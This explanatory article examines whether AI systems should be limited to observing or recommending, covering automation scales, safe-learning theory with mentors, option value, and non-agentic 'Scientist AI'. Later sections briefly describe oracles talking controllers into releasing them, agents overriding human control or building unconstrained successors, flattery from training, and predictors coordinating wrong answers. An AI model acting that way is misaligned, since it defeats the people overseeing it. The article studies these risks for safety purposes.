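# Why some AI systems should remain permanent observers or recommenders rather than acting

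## Observing, recommending and acting

Anyone who deploys an artificial intelligence (AI) system must decide whether it will observe and report, recommend what to do, or act on its own. Some researchers hold that, for certain decisions, a system should be permanently limited to observing or recommending, however well it performs. These are decisions where a mistake could cause great, irreversible damage and nobody can guarantee catching the mistake in time.

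Some supporters of such limits want people to keep every irreversible decision, while others want developers to build the most capable systems as predictors that pursue no goals. Opponents of both positions would let a system act with small permissions at first and grant it larger ones as it continues to perform well. Much of the vocabulary of this dispute is older than today's AI. Engineers who studied undersea robots in the 1970s and air traffic control in the 1990s had to ask how much to leave to a computer, and the distinctions they drew are still useful.

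### One system in three roles

Suppose a hospital installs a system that reads every drug order alongside the patient's laboratory results. One patient takes a drug that leaves the body through the kidneys. Her kidneys are failing, so a dose that was right on Monday is too high by Thursday.

The hospital might run the system as an observer, which reads data and reports but neither proposes nor carries out actions. On Thursday morning, the system shows the pharmacist that the patient's kidney function has fallen by half since the date of the order. Someone still has to recognize that this makes the dose a problem and think of a remedy. The hospital might instead run the system as a recommender, which proposes an action that takes effect only if a person decides to carry it out. The system then proposes half the dose, and the old order stands until a doctor accepts the new one. Or the hospital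 might make it an acting system, whose outputs take effect without a person's decision on each one. The system rewrites the order, the pharmacy sends up the smaller dose, and the doctor may learn of the change on her evening round.

The data and the arithmetic could be identical in all three cases. The cases differ in whether a person has to make a decision before the output affects the patient, so nobody can infer a system's role from its skill.

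The lower roles can still cause harm. If the observer leaves the kidney result off the screen, the patient gets too much of the drug. A recommender can come close to acting in practice because of automation bias, the tendency of people to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Some arrangements that sound cautious are also acting. For example, when a system blocks a suspicious order until someone overrides it, the block takes effect without anyone's approval, and a patient who needs an antibiotic within the hour can die because the order was blocked.

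### Degrees of automation

Engineers have long used a finer division than these three roles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people and computers could share control of remotely operated undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms. A scale of ten levels, from a computer that gives no help to one that ignores the human altogether, is still known by their names. The table below paraphrases the version in the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), an expert panel's report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, and adds the role that corresponds to each level.

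| Level | What the computer does | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help with the decision or the action | None, or observer |
| 2 | Lays out all the options | Recommender |
| 3 | Cuts the options to a few | Recommender |
| 4 | Puts forward one option | Recommender |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion once a person approves | Recommender |
| 6 | Gives a person limited time to veto, then goes ahead | Acting system |
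| 7 | Goes ahead, and always tells a person afterwards | Acting system |
| 8 | Goes ahead, and tells a person who asks | Acting system |
| 9 | Goes ahead, and itself determines whether to tell anyone | Acting system |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no regard to the human | Acting system |

Level 6 is hard to classify because a person is still present and can still stop the action. It counts as acting because a recommender needs a person's decision to go ahead, and missing the chance to veto is not a decision. If the pharmacist is at a cardiac arrest two floors down, a level 5 system leaves the proposed dose on her screen and the old order stands. A level 6 system changes the dose when the time for a veto runs out, though nobody has decided to change it.

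When the clock runs out, the system acts whether or not the pharmacist is watching. A pharmacist who watches and lets the clock run has perhaps decided by omission, but the arrangement doesn't require her to watch. Blanket permission fails for a similar reason. A doctor who signs an instruction letting the system adjust any dose by up to a fifth has made one decision, and the system may then make thousands of its own.

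The scale measures only how far a computer takes over choosing and acting, so a system that spots every failing kidney in the building but offers no options is at level 1, the same as having no system at all. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) addresses this by dividing the work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can be automated to a different degree. The hospital might automate all of the gathering and most of the analysis, let the computer narrow the choice to three doses, and leave a nurse to give the drug. Parasuraman and colleagues meant the model as a basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. They thought the choice mattered because automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it.

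In these terms, an observer automates only gathering and analysis, while a recommender also automates some of the choosing. A system can even do all the physical work of carrying out a choice and still be a recommender rather than an acting system, as long as a person first decides that it should. The National Research Council panel, which had already split information, decision and execution into separate scales, pointed out that a controller who accepts a computer's advice may speak the instruction to the pilot herself or press one key to send it by data link. The computer is recommending in both cases, because the controller makes the decision.

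The panel also divided information automation into six features, which show how much an observer may do. It can filter what the operator sees, send different information to different people, combine raw data into something more useful, such as an estimate of when two aircraft will meet, attach a degree of confidence to what it reports, check one sensor against another, and answer requests. Filtering deserves the most suspicion. A mild form greys out less relevant items, but total filtering removes them from the display, so an observer that recommends nothing can still determine what the operator never thinks about.

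### Autonomy as a design choice

The ten levels describe what the computer does, while *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes what is left for the user. The paper defines five levels for AI agents, which are software built on one or more AI models that takes actions in some environment, such as browsing the web or running code. Each level is named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

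To show the difference, they held the model, the tools and the task constant. The task was to help the user understand how generative AI had affected the US economy since 2022. A user acting as operator plans the research, and the agent offers search terms, summaries and code completions. A collaborator edits the agent's plan, splits the work with it and can take over any part. A consultant comments and redirects but may have no way to take control. An approver hears from the agent only when it hits an obstacle, such as a login screen, or needs approval for something consequential. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

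That last label can be confusing. In Feng and colleagues' scheme, the observer is the human user, who watches an agent with the most freedom, whereas the observer in the hospital example is an AI system with the least.

At the approver level in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, the agent makes most of its choices without asking and stops only for certain actions, some of which the user may specify in advance. The name "approver" can also mislead, because it suggests someone overseeing a recommender, when the agent is an acting system with an approval gate (a point at which a person must say yes) in front of some of its actions. The paper does not settle how an agent could reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval. At the operator level, the agent comes closest to a recommender because it does not execute its own suggestions until the user approves them, and the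 paper describes this arrangement as well suited to high-stakes work that demands expertise.

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. They argue that developers can set it separately from capability, which matters most for permanent limits. A very capable agent can have little autonomy if its developers make it consult the user before each step. Their example of a weak agent with a lot of autonomy is a program that can call only a calculator but runs all day in the background unsupervised. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and act on it. The calculator program has high autonomy and low agency, while an agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has high agency and low autonomy.

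A permanent limit on a capable system makes sense only if autonomy doesn't automatically come with capability. The argument that it doesn't rests on definitions and worked sketches, not experiments. It still seems right as far as it goes, since a hospital can refuse even a superb system the power to rewrite orders. But definitions can't settle whether the hospital would keep refusing.

The same paper proposes putting the idea into practice through autonomy certificates, issued by an independent body. Each certificate would state the highest level at which a particular agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and surroundings. If the developer adds a tool or moves the agent to a new environment, the certificate may lapse, and the developer would then have to apply again. To find an agent's level, evaluators would first run it with no user involvement, then add more in stages until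 the agent passed some threshold of success. The result would therefore depend partly on the agent's capability. An agent built to stop and wait for permission would fail the first round and receive a lower level, as intended, but an agent that just rarely needs help would receive the highest level.

### Stakes, irreversibility and recovery

The case for a permanent limit rests on three features of decisions that people often mention together. Stakes are the size of the worst loss a wrong decision could cause. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its harm by any acceptable means. Recovery means noticing a wrong action, stopping it and restoring what was lost soon enough to matter. The hospital again provides examples of how these features can vary independently.

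Stakes can be high even when the harm is reversible. If a payment system sends a hospital's annual drug budget to the wrong supplier, the sum is very large, but the hospital can get the money back because the supplier is known and solvent.

An irreversible action can have low stakes. For example, a laboratory system might discard a routine blood sample taken before a patient's treatment began. Nobody can replace it, because the patient has since had the drug, but the only loss is one line in the patient's chart.

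The chance of recovery can differ even when the worst outcome and its reversibility are the same. If two patients receive the same overdose of morphine, the worst outcome for both is death, which is irreversible. One is on a ward, where a nurse sees his breathing slow and gives him the antidote. The other has gone home to an empty flat, where there is nobody to notice and treat him.

So recovery depends on the people and equipment around an action at least as much as on the action. The National Research Council panel put the matter in terms of time. After a failure in air traffic control, it held, the important safety consequences depend on the margin by which the available time exceeds the time a controller needs to respond:

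margin = available time − response time

When the margin is negative, even a sound remedy from the controller arrives too late. The panel also expected automation to lengthen the response time by weakening controllers' grasp of the traffic and their manual skills, though it conceded that nobody knew how fast such skills decay in air traffic control. Even so, a hospital or a control centre can't measure its capacity for recovery once, before it automates, and assume that the figure will hold.

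A permanent limit is easiest to defend when the stakes are high, the harm is irreversible and recovery is not assured. People can absorb a mistake if the stakes are low, repair it if the harm is reversible, and catch it before the worst happens if recovery is assured. Someone who opposes a limit on a given decision therefore needs to show only that one of the three conditions doesn't hold.

### Three different claims

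"This system should only advise" can mean at least three things, and many arguments go wrong because people mean different ones.

A permanent limit can apply to a kind of decision, whichever system is involved and however well it scores. On this view, for instance, no system should withdraw life support without a doctor's decision. The National Research Council panel recommended something close to this. It favoured high levels of automation for tasks with little uncertainty and risk, such as handing an aircraft over to the next controller. For riskier tasks, it said automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred option. Instructing a pilot is one of these riskier tasks, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow the instruction wrongly. The panel's limit was firm but not permanent, since it also listed what designers would have to guard against if they considered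 going further.

The sentence can also mean that a kind of system should be limited, whatever task someone gives it. For example, Feng and colleagues mention researchers who think that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents.

The claim that an AI system should only observe or recommend can also mean that today's systems should be limited this way until they improve. The hospital's system only advises this year because it gets one dose in two hundred wrong, and the hospital will reconsider when the error rate falls to one in twenty thousand. Some companies build this claim into their products by selling agents that gain permissions in stages as they continue to perform well.

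A limit can be permanent only if it applies to certain decisions or certain systems. A limit that lasts until systems improve is temporary, even if the improvement takes fifty years.

The two restrictions that can be permanent are also independent of each other. A simple dosing formula that sends orders straight to the pharmacy pursues no goals, so it doesn't break a rule against goal-seeking systems, but it does break a rule that doctors must decide every dose. An ambitious agent that can freely rearrange the hospital's meeting rooms makes no irreversible decisions, yet some people would rather nobody built that kind of system.

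Evidence also affects the three claims differently. A fall in the error rate is directly relevant to a limit meant to last only until the system improves, but it may not matter to someone who thinks a doctor must answer for the withdrawal of life support. When it's unclear which claim a person holds, it helps to ask what finding would make her lift the limit. If she names an error rate, she is waiting for a better system.

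## The case for keeping irreversible decisions with people

Some people would keep the limit whatever error rate a system reached. They want a person to make every irreversible decision, and their argument usually has four steps:

1. Nobody can undo certain errors.
2. A system that makes enough decisions will sooner or later make one of those errors.
3. Trial and error can't teach the system to avoid them, because the lesson arrives only with the catastrophe.
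4. A person should therefore make any decision that could lead to one.

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026), a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, offers a practical version of this view. It would allow full automation for some work, within preset safety constraints. For high-consequence decisions, where an error could do major physical, social or environmental harm, it would hand control to a human before the system acts.

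Some errors can't be undone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) points out that a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards. But people also make irreversible mistakes, so the case for leaving such decisions to them needs the further premise that a person would err less often or less disastrously than the system, or that a human decision is worth having for some reason other than its accuracy.

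### Small risks, repeated

The claim that a busy system will eventually err is a matter of arithmetic. If every decision carries the same chance p of catastrophe, and the decisions are independent, then over n decisions

chance of at least one catastrophe = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If one dose change in 100,000 kills a patient, the chance of at least one death is about 1% after 1,000 changes, 9.5% after 10,000, and 63% after 100,000. A hospital that changes 300 doses a day makes 100,000 changes in eleven months, and a hundred such hospitals running the same system together make that many in under four days. Keeping the chance of a death below 1% over 100,000 changes would require a risk of about 1 in 10 million per change, and showing that a system was that safe would take a great deal of evidence.

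If doctors made those 300 changes a day with the same error rate, the hospital would still reach 63% on the same date. Repetition is therefore an argument against the system only if it errs more often than doctors do or makes more decisions than they would. It quite likely would make more, since it costs almost nothing to run and might revise each dose every hour instead of once a day.

The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but copies of one system may share a fault. In the extreme case, all of the risk comes from a single hidden flaw, which has a 1 in 100,000 chance of existing and would make every one of the 100,000 changes fatal. The expected number of deaths is still one, but the chance of any death falls from 63% to 1 in 100,000, while the worst case grows from a handful of deaths to 100,000. Doctors who trained in different places rarely all make the same mistake in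 the same week. This difference favours the doctors when simultaneous failures would be much worse than the same number of scattered ones.

### Traps

An engineer might hope that the risk per decision would fall as the system learned. In reinforcement learning, the system, called an agent, tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour. Much of the theory assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so the loss from any mistake is temporary. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) drops that assumption and allows for traps, which are states an agent can enter but not leave.

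An asymptotically optimal agent eventually does as well as possible from the position it has reached, in any environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. This guarantee is weak because an agent that has fallen into a pit it can't escape still meets it by doing the best it can there.

Cohen and colleagues proved that, for any event, even an agent with this weak guarantee will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose the ability to cause it. Such events include the agent's own destruction, so the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

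The proof begins with an agent that tries some course of action a few times, gets poor results, and never tries it again. One of the environments in which it must do well is consistent with everything it has seen so far, but the next attempt there would bring maximal reward forever. An agent that gave up would fall short in that environment, so it has to keep trying everything. If each attempt at something dangerous has at least a chance ε of causing the disaster, the chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n, which shrinks towards zero just as the hospital's chance of a clean record does. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, and it bothered him that he might be missing an enormous opportunity.

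The theorem assumes that the real environment offers no route to near-maximal reward forever, and it covers only agents guaranteed to find the best policy eventually. An agent that starts with beliefs about its environment and weighs the odds may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk, though it may then never find the best policy. So the theorem doesn't show that every learning system is doomed, but it does show that an agent can't safely insist on finding out everything for itself. That is close to the premise needed to argue for keeping irreversible decisions with people.

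### Asking for help

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, who could be a person. The greater the expected information from the mentor's actions, the more likely Mentee is to hand over control. There is a finite amount to learn, so the chance of a handover falls to zero, and Mentee's performance comes to match or exceed the mentor's.

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a simulated grid of 100 cells, each with a one-in-five chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise wandered at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee did better than its mentor and better than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. Cohen and colleagues claim only that Mentee explores safely. It can still walk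 into a trap when it generalizes wrongly from what it has learned.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, measure how well an agent avoids catastrophe compared with a mentor. They multiply together the agent's chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, do the same for the mentor, and define the agent's regret as the difference between the two products. The agent never observes these chances and learns only by asking the mentor what to do.

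Their first theorem shows that, in the worst case, an agent that asks a mentor about a vanishing share of its decisions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would certainly have avoided one. To prove this, they divide the possible situations into many small regions, so that the mentor's answer in one gives no information about the others. An agent that rarely asks has to guess in most regions. Each wrong guess adds only a slight risk, but together they make catastrophe nearly certain.

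The outlook improves if the mentor's decision rule belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn, and if the agent can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones. Under these conditions, Plaut, Zhu and Russell's algorithm follows its best guess at the mentor's rule most of the time and asks the mentor whenever a situation is too different from those it has already asked about. Its regret and its rate of asking both fall to zero as the number of decisions grows.

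The rate can fall very slowly, though. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the upper limit on the number of questions in T decisions is T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. For a million decisions, the limit is about 100,000 questions with one dimension and about 720,000 with ten. The algorithm may ask fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Plaut and colleagues extended the result in 2025 to settings where each action affects which situations come next, and where the agent must earn rewards as well as avoid disaster. In their example, an agent faces two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without outside help, it can't tell which is which. With a mentor, it can eventually perform nearly as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often. The proof requires a perfect measure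 of how similar two situations are, which they compare to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, something nobody has built.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a way to make an agent cautious by changing what it expects. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's model of the world also allows for a huge loss, −L. After a long run of good results, the agent has little to gain and much to lose by trying anything new. When the value it predicts falls below a fixed threshold, a mentor takes over. If L is large enough, the agent never causes a disaster that a sufficiently short program can describe unless a mentor has already caused it. The expected number of these safety handovers is finite over the agent's lifetime. Mentors also take scheduled turns, which grow rarer but never end, and the chance that one begins at the millionth step is still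 1%.

Nobody can compute this agent exactly, and it is only as safe as its mentors. It also treats good surprises like bad ones, so it can't achieve results that none of its mentors could. Ebtekar and Cohen add that it might create a successor without the same constraints, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

An agent may not need a mentor if it can decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) proves two impossibility results on the need for caution and its limits, and gives a cautious algorithm that learns well as long as the mix of situations stays fixed.

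In the models with a mentor, the agent comes to ask for help only rarely, but it still needs to ask sometimes. This only partly supports a permanent limit, because an agent that asks about unfamiliar cases and handles the rest itself is still an acting system. The theorems describe conditions under which it could safely do this. No real system meets those conditions at present, but that may change as the technology develops.

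### What waiting is worth

Economists developed a different argument for caution in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wild land that could not be restored after development. People might later learn that the land was worth more than they had thought, which is a reason to delay developing it. Henry published a similar analysis the same year. The value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment is now called quasi-option value. The OECD notes that it arises only with uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn more.

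Suppose an AI system that manages a region's water recommends flooding a valley to make a reservoir. The reservoir would bring a benefit of 10 in the first period. In the second, there is a 0.9 probability of another 10 and a 0.1 probability of a loss of 150 from poison in the soil seeping into the water. One period of tests would show whether the soil holds the poison.

| Choice | First period | Second period, on average | Expected total |
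|---|---|---|---|
| Flood now, with no way back | 10 | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 150 = −6 | 4 |
| Test first, flood only if the soil is clean | 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 |
| Flood now, drain in time if the soil is poisoned | 10 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 19 |
| Never flood | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Testing first is worth 9, while flooding now is worth 4 and never flooding is worth nothing. Testing is the best choice even for a water company that cares only about average outcomes. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes two quantities that are both called option value. Quasi-option value is the value of learning, given that the valley is still intact. Here it is 9, because a company that waited and learned nothing would not flood and would gain nothing. The other is the net value of keeping the valley intact when tests are on the way, which is 9 − 4 = 5.

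The third row shows why irreversibility matters so much. If the company could drain the valley in time, flooding it at once would be worth 19. That is 15 more than in the first row, the expected loss from a one-in-ten chance of losing 150. Being able to drain the valley would be worth more to the company than the test results, provided that the drainage worked when needed.

The tests also have to be reasonably informative. If they have a probability q of settling the matter, waiting is worth 9q, so the company does better to wait than to flood now only if q is above 4/9.

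### From delay to permanence

Quasi-option value is a reason to wait, but a permanent limit on AI action needs another justification. Once the tests come back clean, there is no longer a reason to wait. If the uncertainty never resolves, waiting provides no information, and the irreversible act has the higher expected value: 4 for flooding now, against 0 for never flooding. Quasi-option value also gives no reason to leave the decision to a person, since an AI system allowed to act could order the tests and do the same calculation.

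One possible reason for extra caution is aversion to ruin. Suppose the company faces the same gamble in valley after valley, with no tests available, and a poisoned reservoir would close it for good. On average, it floods nine valleys successfully, gaining 180, before flooding one that costs it a net 140. The average total is a gain of 40, so a company that considers only averages should keep flooding, even though it is certain to close eventually. If the loss were a city's only water supply, many people would refuse the gamble whatever the average.

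Over an endless run of decisions, any fixed risk of ruin eventually leads to ruin, so someone averse to ruin can reject every fixed error rate. The risk would have to keep falling, fast enough that the sum of all future risks stays small. This is why Plaut and colleagues require the total chance of catastrophe to approach the mentor's, while standard theory would accept a small average loss. But a person with a fixed error rate would also eventually cause ruin. Aversion to ruin is therefore a good reason to take fewer of these risks, but it does little to show that people should be the ones to take them.

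Another possible reason is doubt about the probabilities themselves. If p is the chance of poison, flooding now is worth 20 − 160p, which is positive only when p is below 12.5%. The company's estimate was 10%. If its geologists can say only that the chance is between 5% and 30%, the expected result could range from a gain of 12 to a loss of 28. A company that prepares for the worst of these would not flood the valley.

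*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) tested this kind of caution in simulation. It compared agents that start from a single probability that the world is risky with an agent that leaves the probability open and guards against the worst case. The cautious agent avoided the trap without needing a correct starting guess, but it did substantially worse than the others in a fairly safe setting. Such doubt can last a very long time, particularly about events that have never happened, but it isn't permanent in principle. Good evidence would narrow the range of plausible probabilities and remove this reason for the limit.

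The demand that someone answer for the decision doesn't depend on probabilities. Suppose a doctor withdraws life support and the patient's daughter asks him why. He can give his reasons, listen when she tells him what he overlooked, apologize, and lose his licence if he was careless. A system can print reasons, but it has no licence to lose. If the harm were reversible, the hospital could put it right. Since it isn't, a person who answers for it may be all the daughter can get.

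The argument that a person should answer for irreversible decisions can support a permanent limit, because it would hold even if the system never made a mistake. But the limit may also do serious harm. If a system got one such decision in 20,000 wrong and doctors got one in 5,000 wrong, leaving 100,000 decisions to doctors would mean 15 more irreversible mistakes. A supporter of the limit has to hold that having an answerable person justifies those mistakes.

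The hospital's director could take responsibility for installing the system, much as a manufacturer answers for a drug without choosing who takes it. She could defend the policy, but she couldn't tell the daughter why the system made the decision it did about her father. This is a strong reason to keep decisions with people when they depend on someone's circumstances and wishes, but a weak one for decisions such as shutting a valve at a chemical plant, where the neighbours mostly want competent engineering.

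Accountability also requires the person who signs off on a decision to have actually judged it. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* lists oversight by people with the necessary competence, training and authority as one of its oversight measures. A doctor who has no time to question a recommendation can take the blame for it, but he can't explain the reasoning because it wasn't his.

### When waiting does the damage

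Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argues that inaction can also do grave harm. He uses this point to criticize the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back from actions that might do grave harm even when the harm is unproven. Because every option carries some such risk, he argues, a strict version of the principle forbids them all, including doing nothing. The OECD likewise recognizes that irreversibility can affect both the benefits and the costs of a decision.

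In a hospital, requiring a doctor to make the decision can easily contribute to an irreversible loss. Suppose that at three in the morning the system recommends a lower dose for a patient whose kidneys are failing. The only doctor on duty is in surgery until six, and by then the kidneys are beyond saving.

The best reply is that the limit determines who decides and still lets that person act. A doctor who sees the recommendation at three can accept it within a minute. The limit's drawbacks are therefore the delay and any mistakes the doctor makes, and a hospital can reduce the delay by having more doctors on duty. *Learning When Not to Learn* adds that a single action can be catastrophic but rarely brings an arbitrarily large benefit, which is a reason to treat the risks of acting and of waiting differently.

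This reply works only when a person has time to decide. No driver could approve an airbag before it inflates, and people would die if a rule required it. Even when there is time, someone has to compare the losses. In the reservoir example, a drought might cause permanent damage while the company waits for its tests. The company should still wait if that damage comes to less than 5, and flood at once if it comes to more. The objection therefore narrows the position from every irreversible decision to those that a person can make in time and where the harm from waiting is small compared with the worst that acting could do.

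### A ban on one kind of agent

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, also want people to keep control, but they would restrict a kind of system instead of a kind of decision. They oppose agents that can write and execute their own code beyond predefined constraints, and they place these agents at the top of a five-level scale.

| Type of system | What the model controls | What people still control |
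|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
| Router | When the program takes each path | How functions work |
| Tool call | How functions run | Which functions run |
| Multi-step agent | Which functions run, when and how | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | Everything, including new code | Nothing |

They single out the top level because developers keep more control below it. There, people decide which functions an agent has, so they can leave out the dangerous ones or block it from contacting third parties. A top-level agent, which writes and runs new code, can create security breaches that its developers never foresaw and may be able to override human control altogether.

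Mitchell and colleagues accept semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control. They think these systems offer a better balance of risk and benefit than fully autonomous ones, though how good it is depends on the task, the degree of autonomy and how people are involved. Supporters of artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system with broad human-level ability, hope it could help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues respond that people should still keep some control over it if anyone builds it.

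Mitchell and colleagues reached this position by reviewing research papers, product descriptions and news reports, and asking how greater autonomy would affect each of 14 values, including safety, privacy and accuracy. They concluded that risks increase as people give up more control, and they cite a false missile warning in 1980 as an example of what human checking can catch. Their review is carefully reasoned, but it doesn't measure how much harm agents do at each level of autonomy. They also say they find no clear benefit in full autonomy, although their review describes several benefits that grow as autonomy increases, such as efficiency and more relevant results. To support the ban, they would need to show that full autonomy adds little to what a multi-step agent can already provide.

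The scope of the ban also depends heavily on the words "beyond predefined constraints". A coding agent that writes and runs programs inside a sealed test environment fits the description in their table, which mentions only creating and executing new code. But it seems to fall outside the ban as they state it in the text, because the environment is a constraint that people set in advance. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, uses a much stricter test, counting a system as fully autonomous only if it performs all tasks without oversight or control. It reports that no such agents are in operation yet.

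The ban would also leave many irreversible decisions open to AI systems. A multi-step agent can't write new code, but if its developers give it a function that deletes a hospital's backups, it can delete them without asking anyone. Mitchell and colleagues say human judgment remains essential for high-stakes decisions. To enforce that, someone would have to restrict particular functions as well as the top level of the scale.

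## The case for building predictors that pursue no goals

Mitchell and colleagues would limit an agent's permissions by denying it access to dangerous functions, but a developer can lift that limit by adding one function. Other researchers want developers to build the limit into the system itself. They propose non-agentic AI, which explains and predicts but pursues no goals through its outputs, whatever permissions it has.

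Proponents want predictors that pursue no goals, rather than just systems that can't act, because advice also affects the world. Suppose a hospital trains a system to recommend drugs and scores it on how well the results match its predictions. Even if the system can't change drug orders itself, it could raise its score by steering doctors towards treatments with easily foreseen results, including some that are worse for the patient.

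### Oracles and tools

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom examined an early version of the idea in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). Their "oracle AI" is sealed off from the world and only answers questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous.

Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, explain why sealing off an oracle is not enough. Even if the seal is perfect, people still receive the oracle's answers, and a skilled enough oracle might trick its controllers into giving it more control. Armstrong and O'Rorke mention informal experiments in which one person played the oracle and succeeded surprisingly often in talking another into releasing it. They therefore assume the worst case, in which escaping earns the oracle its highest possible reward and at least one of its available answers would let it escape.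 One of their remedies is a "low-bandwidth" oracle, which can only choose from a list of answers that people know or strongly suspect to be safe.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew a simpler distinction between tools and agents in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). Both work out which action would maximize a chosen quantity. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool displays it with its likely consequences and some alternatives. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which finds a route and leaves the driver free to ignore it. A tool in this sense is a recommender, but it still searches for the best action.

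### How Scientist AI would work

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would do less than Karnofsky's tool. It would estimate how likely statements are to be true and leave the search for actions to others. The paper's lead author, Yoshua Bengio, helped develop the neural networks behind today's AI.

Bengio and colleagues describe agency as resting on three pillars, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge. Affordances are what a system can do in the world. Goal-directedness means favouring one outcome over another when nothing else separates them. A chess program is goal-directed because it favours winning over losing. A program trained only to label pictures as accurately as possible is not, though it would become goal-directed if its developers made one label count double.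 Bengio and colleagues think an AI needs all three to escape human control in the ways they fear. They would keep the intelligence, remove the goal-directedness and limit the affordances to reporting probabilities.

Proponents of predictors without goals argue that current training methods introduce goals in two ways. A model that learns to continue human text learns to imitate people, who have goals, including staying alive. Developers then reward the model for answers that users like, so its training depends on how its answers affect people. *The Case for Scientist AI*, published by LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio set up to develop such predictors, attributes chatbots' flattery to this second stage.

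The design tries to avoid imitation by changing how the system interprets text. If a Flat Earth Society web page contains the claim that the Earth is accelerating upwards, the system records as fact only that the claim appears there. It treats whether the claim is true as a separate unknown and assigns it a probability.

A world model then generates theories, in the form of causes and effects, that might explain the records. For the hospital's patient, a bad kidney result could come from failing kidneys, a faulty analyser or a mix-up of samples. Each theory gets a posterior weight, which is its probability in light of the data:

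posterior weight ∝ prior weight × probability of the data if the theory is true

A theory's prior weight halves with each extra bit needed to state it, so a theory 10 bits longer than its rival starts with 1/1,024 of the rival's weight. If the longer theory makes the observed data 2,048 times as probable as the rival does, it ends up with twice the rival's weight.

The second component, the inference machine, takes a question and a possible answer and returns the probability that the answer is right. It should average over all the theories in proportion to their weights. Exact averaging would take far too much computing, so a neural network learns to approximate it, partly by training on data simulated from the theories. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, whose rules fit on a page although playing well takes a large network. The inference machine keeps no memory between questions,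 so the same question always gets the same answer.

Finally, the training objective depends only on a fixed set of data and the prior. Training adjusts the network's parameters until its probabilities match those the theories imply. What happens after someone reads an answer doesn't affect the score, so training never rewards the network for steering the hospital's doctors.

Each well-posed question has one correct probability under this scheme, and more computing power should bring the network's answer closer to it. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect this to make the network safer, but expect agents to become more dangerous with more computing power. The safety gain depends on the world model finding the right theories, which nobody can guarantee. They compare the search to mapping every mountain on Earth with only an altimeter. When they wrote, researchers had tried the methods only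 on short theories in particular fields, using networks much smaller than the leading models.

### LawZero's safety case

Bengio announced the launch of LawZero on June 3, 2025 (TIME, *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*). *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues formally that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the odds of a specified harm beyond a set limit even with a safety filter on its answers. The argument covers only harms that require many coordinated errors by the predictor, or very large ones. To help a plot succeed, for instance, the predictor might have to underestimate the risk in one answer after another without contradicting itself.

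Their main theorem has a simple form:

chance that training yields a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If all possible predictors are grouped by how far each falls short of the training target, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most that training could multiply such a share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. Those figures are invented, and the theorem is reassuring only if the real ones are small.

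Bengio argued in the conference talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that agentic predictors make up an exponentially small share of all predictors. If a plot needs 30 wrong answers, and each answer has an even chance of being wrong in the way the plot needs, about one predictor in a billion will make all 30 errors. But this calculation assumes the errors are independent. A network that had learned to underrate one poison would make all 30 errors if the questions were all about that poison. The factor C has to cover any tendency of training to favour such patterns by accident, so much of the argument depends on a quantity that is hard to measure.

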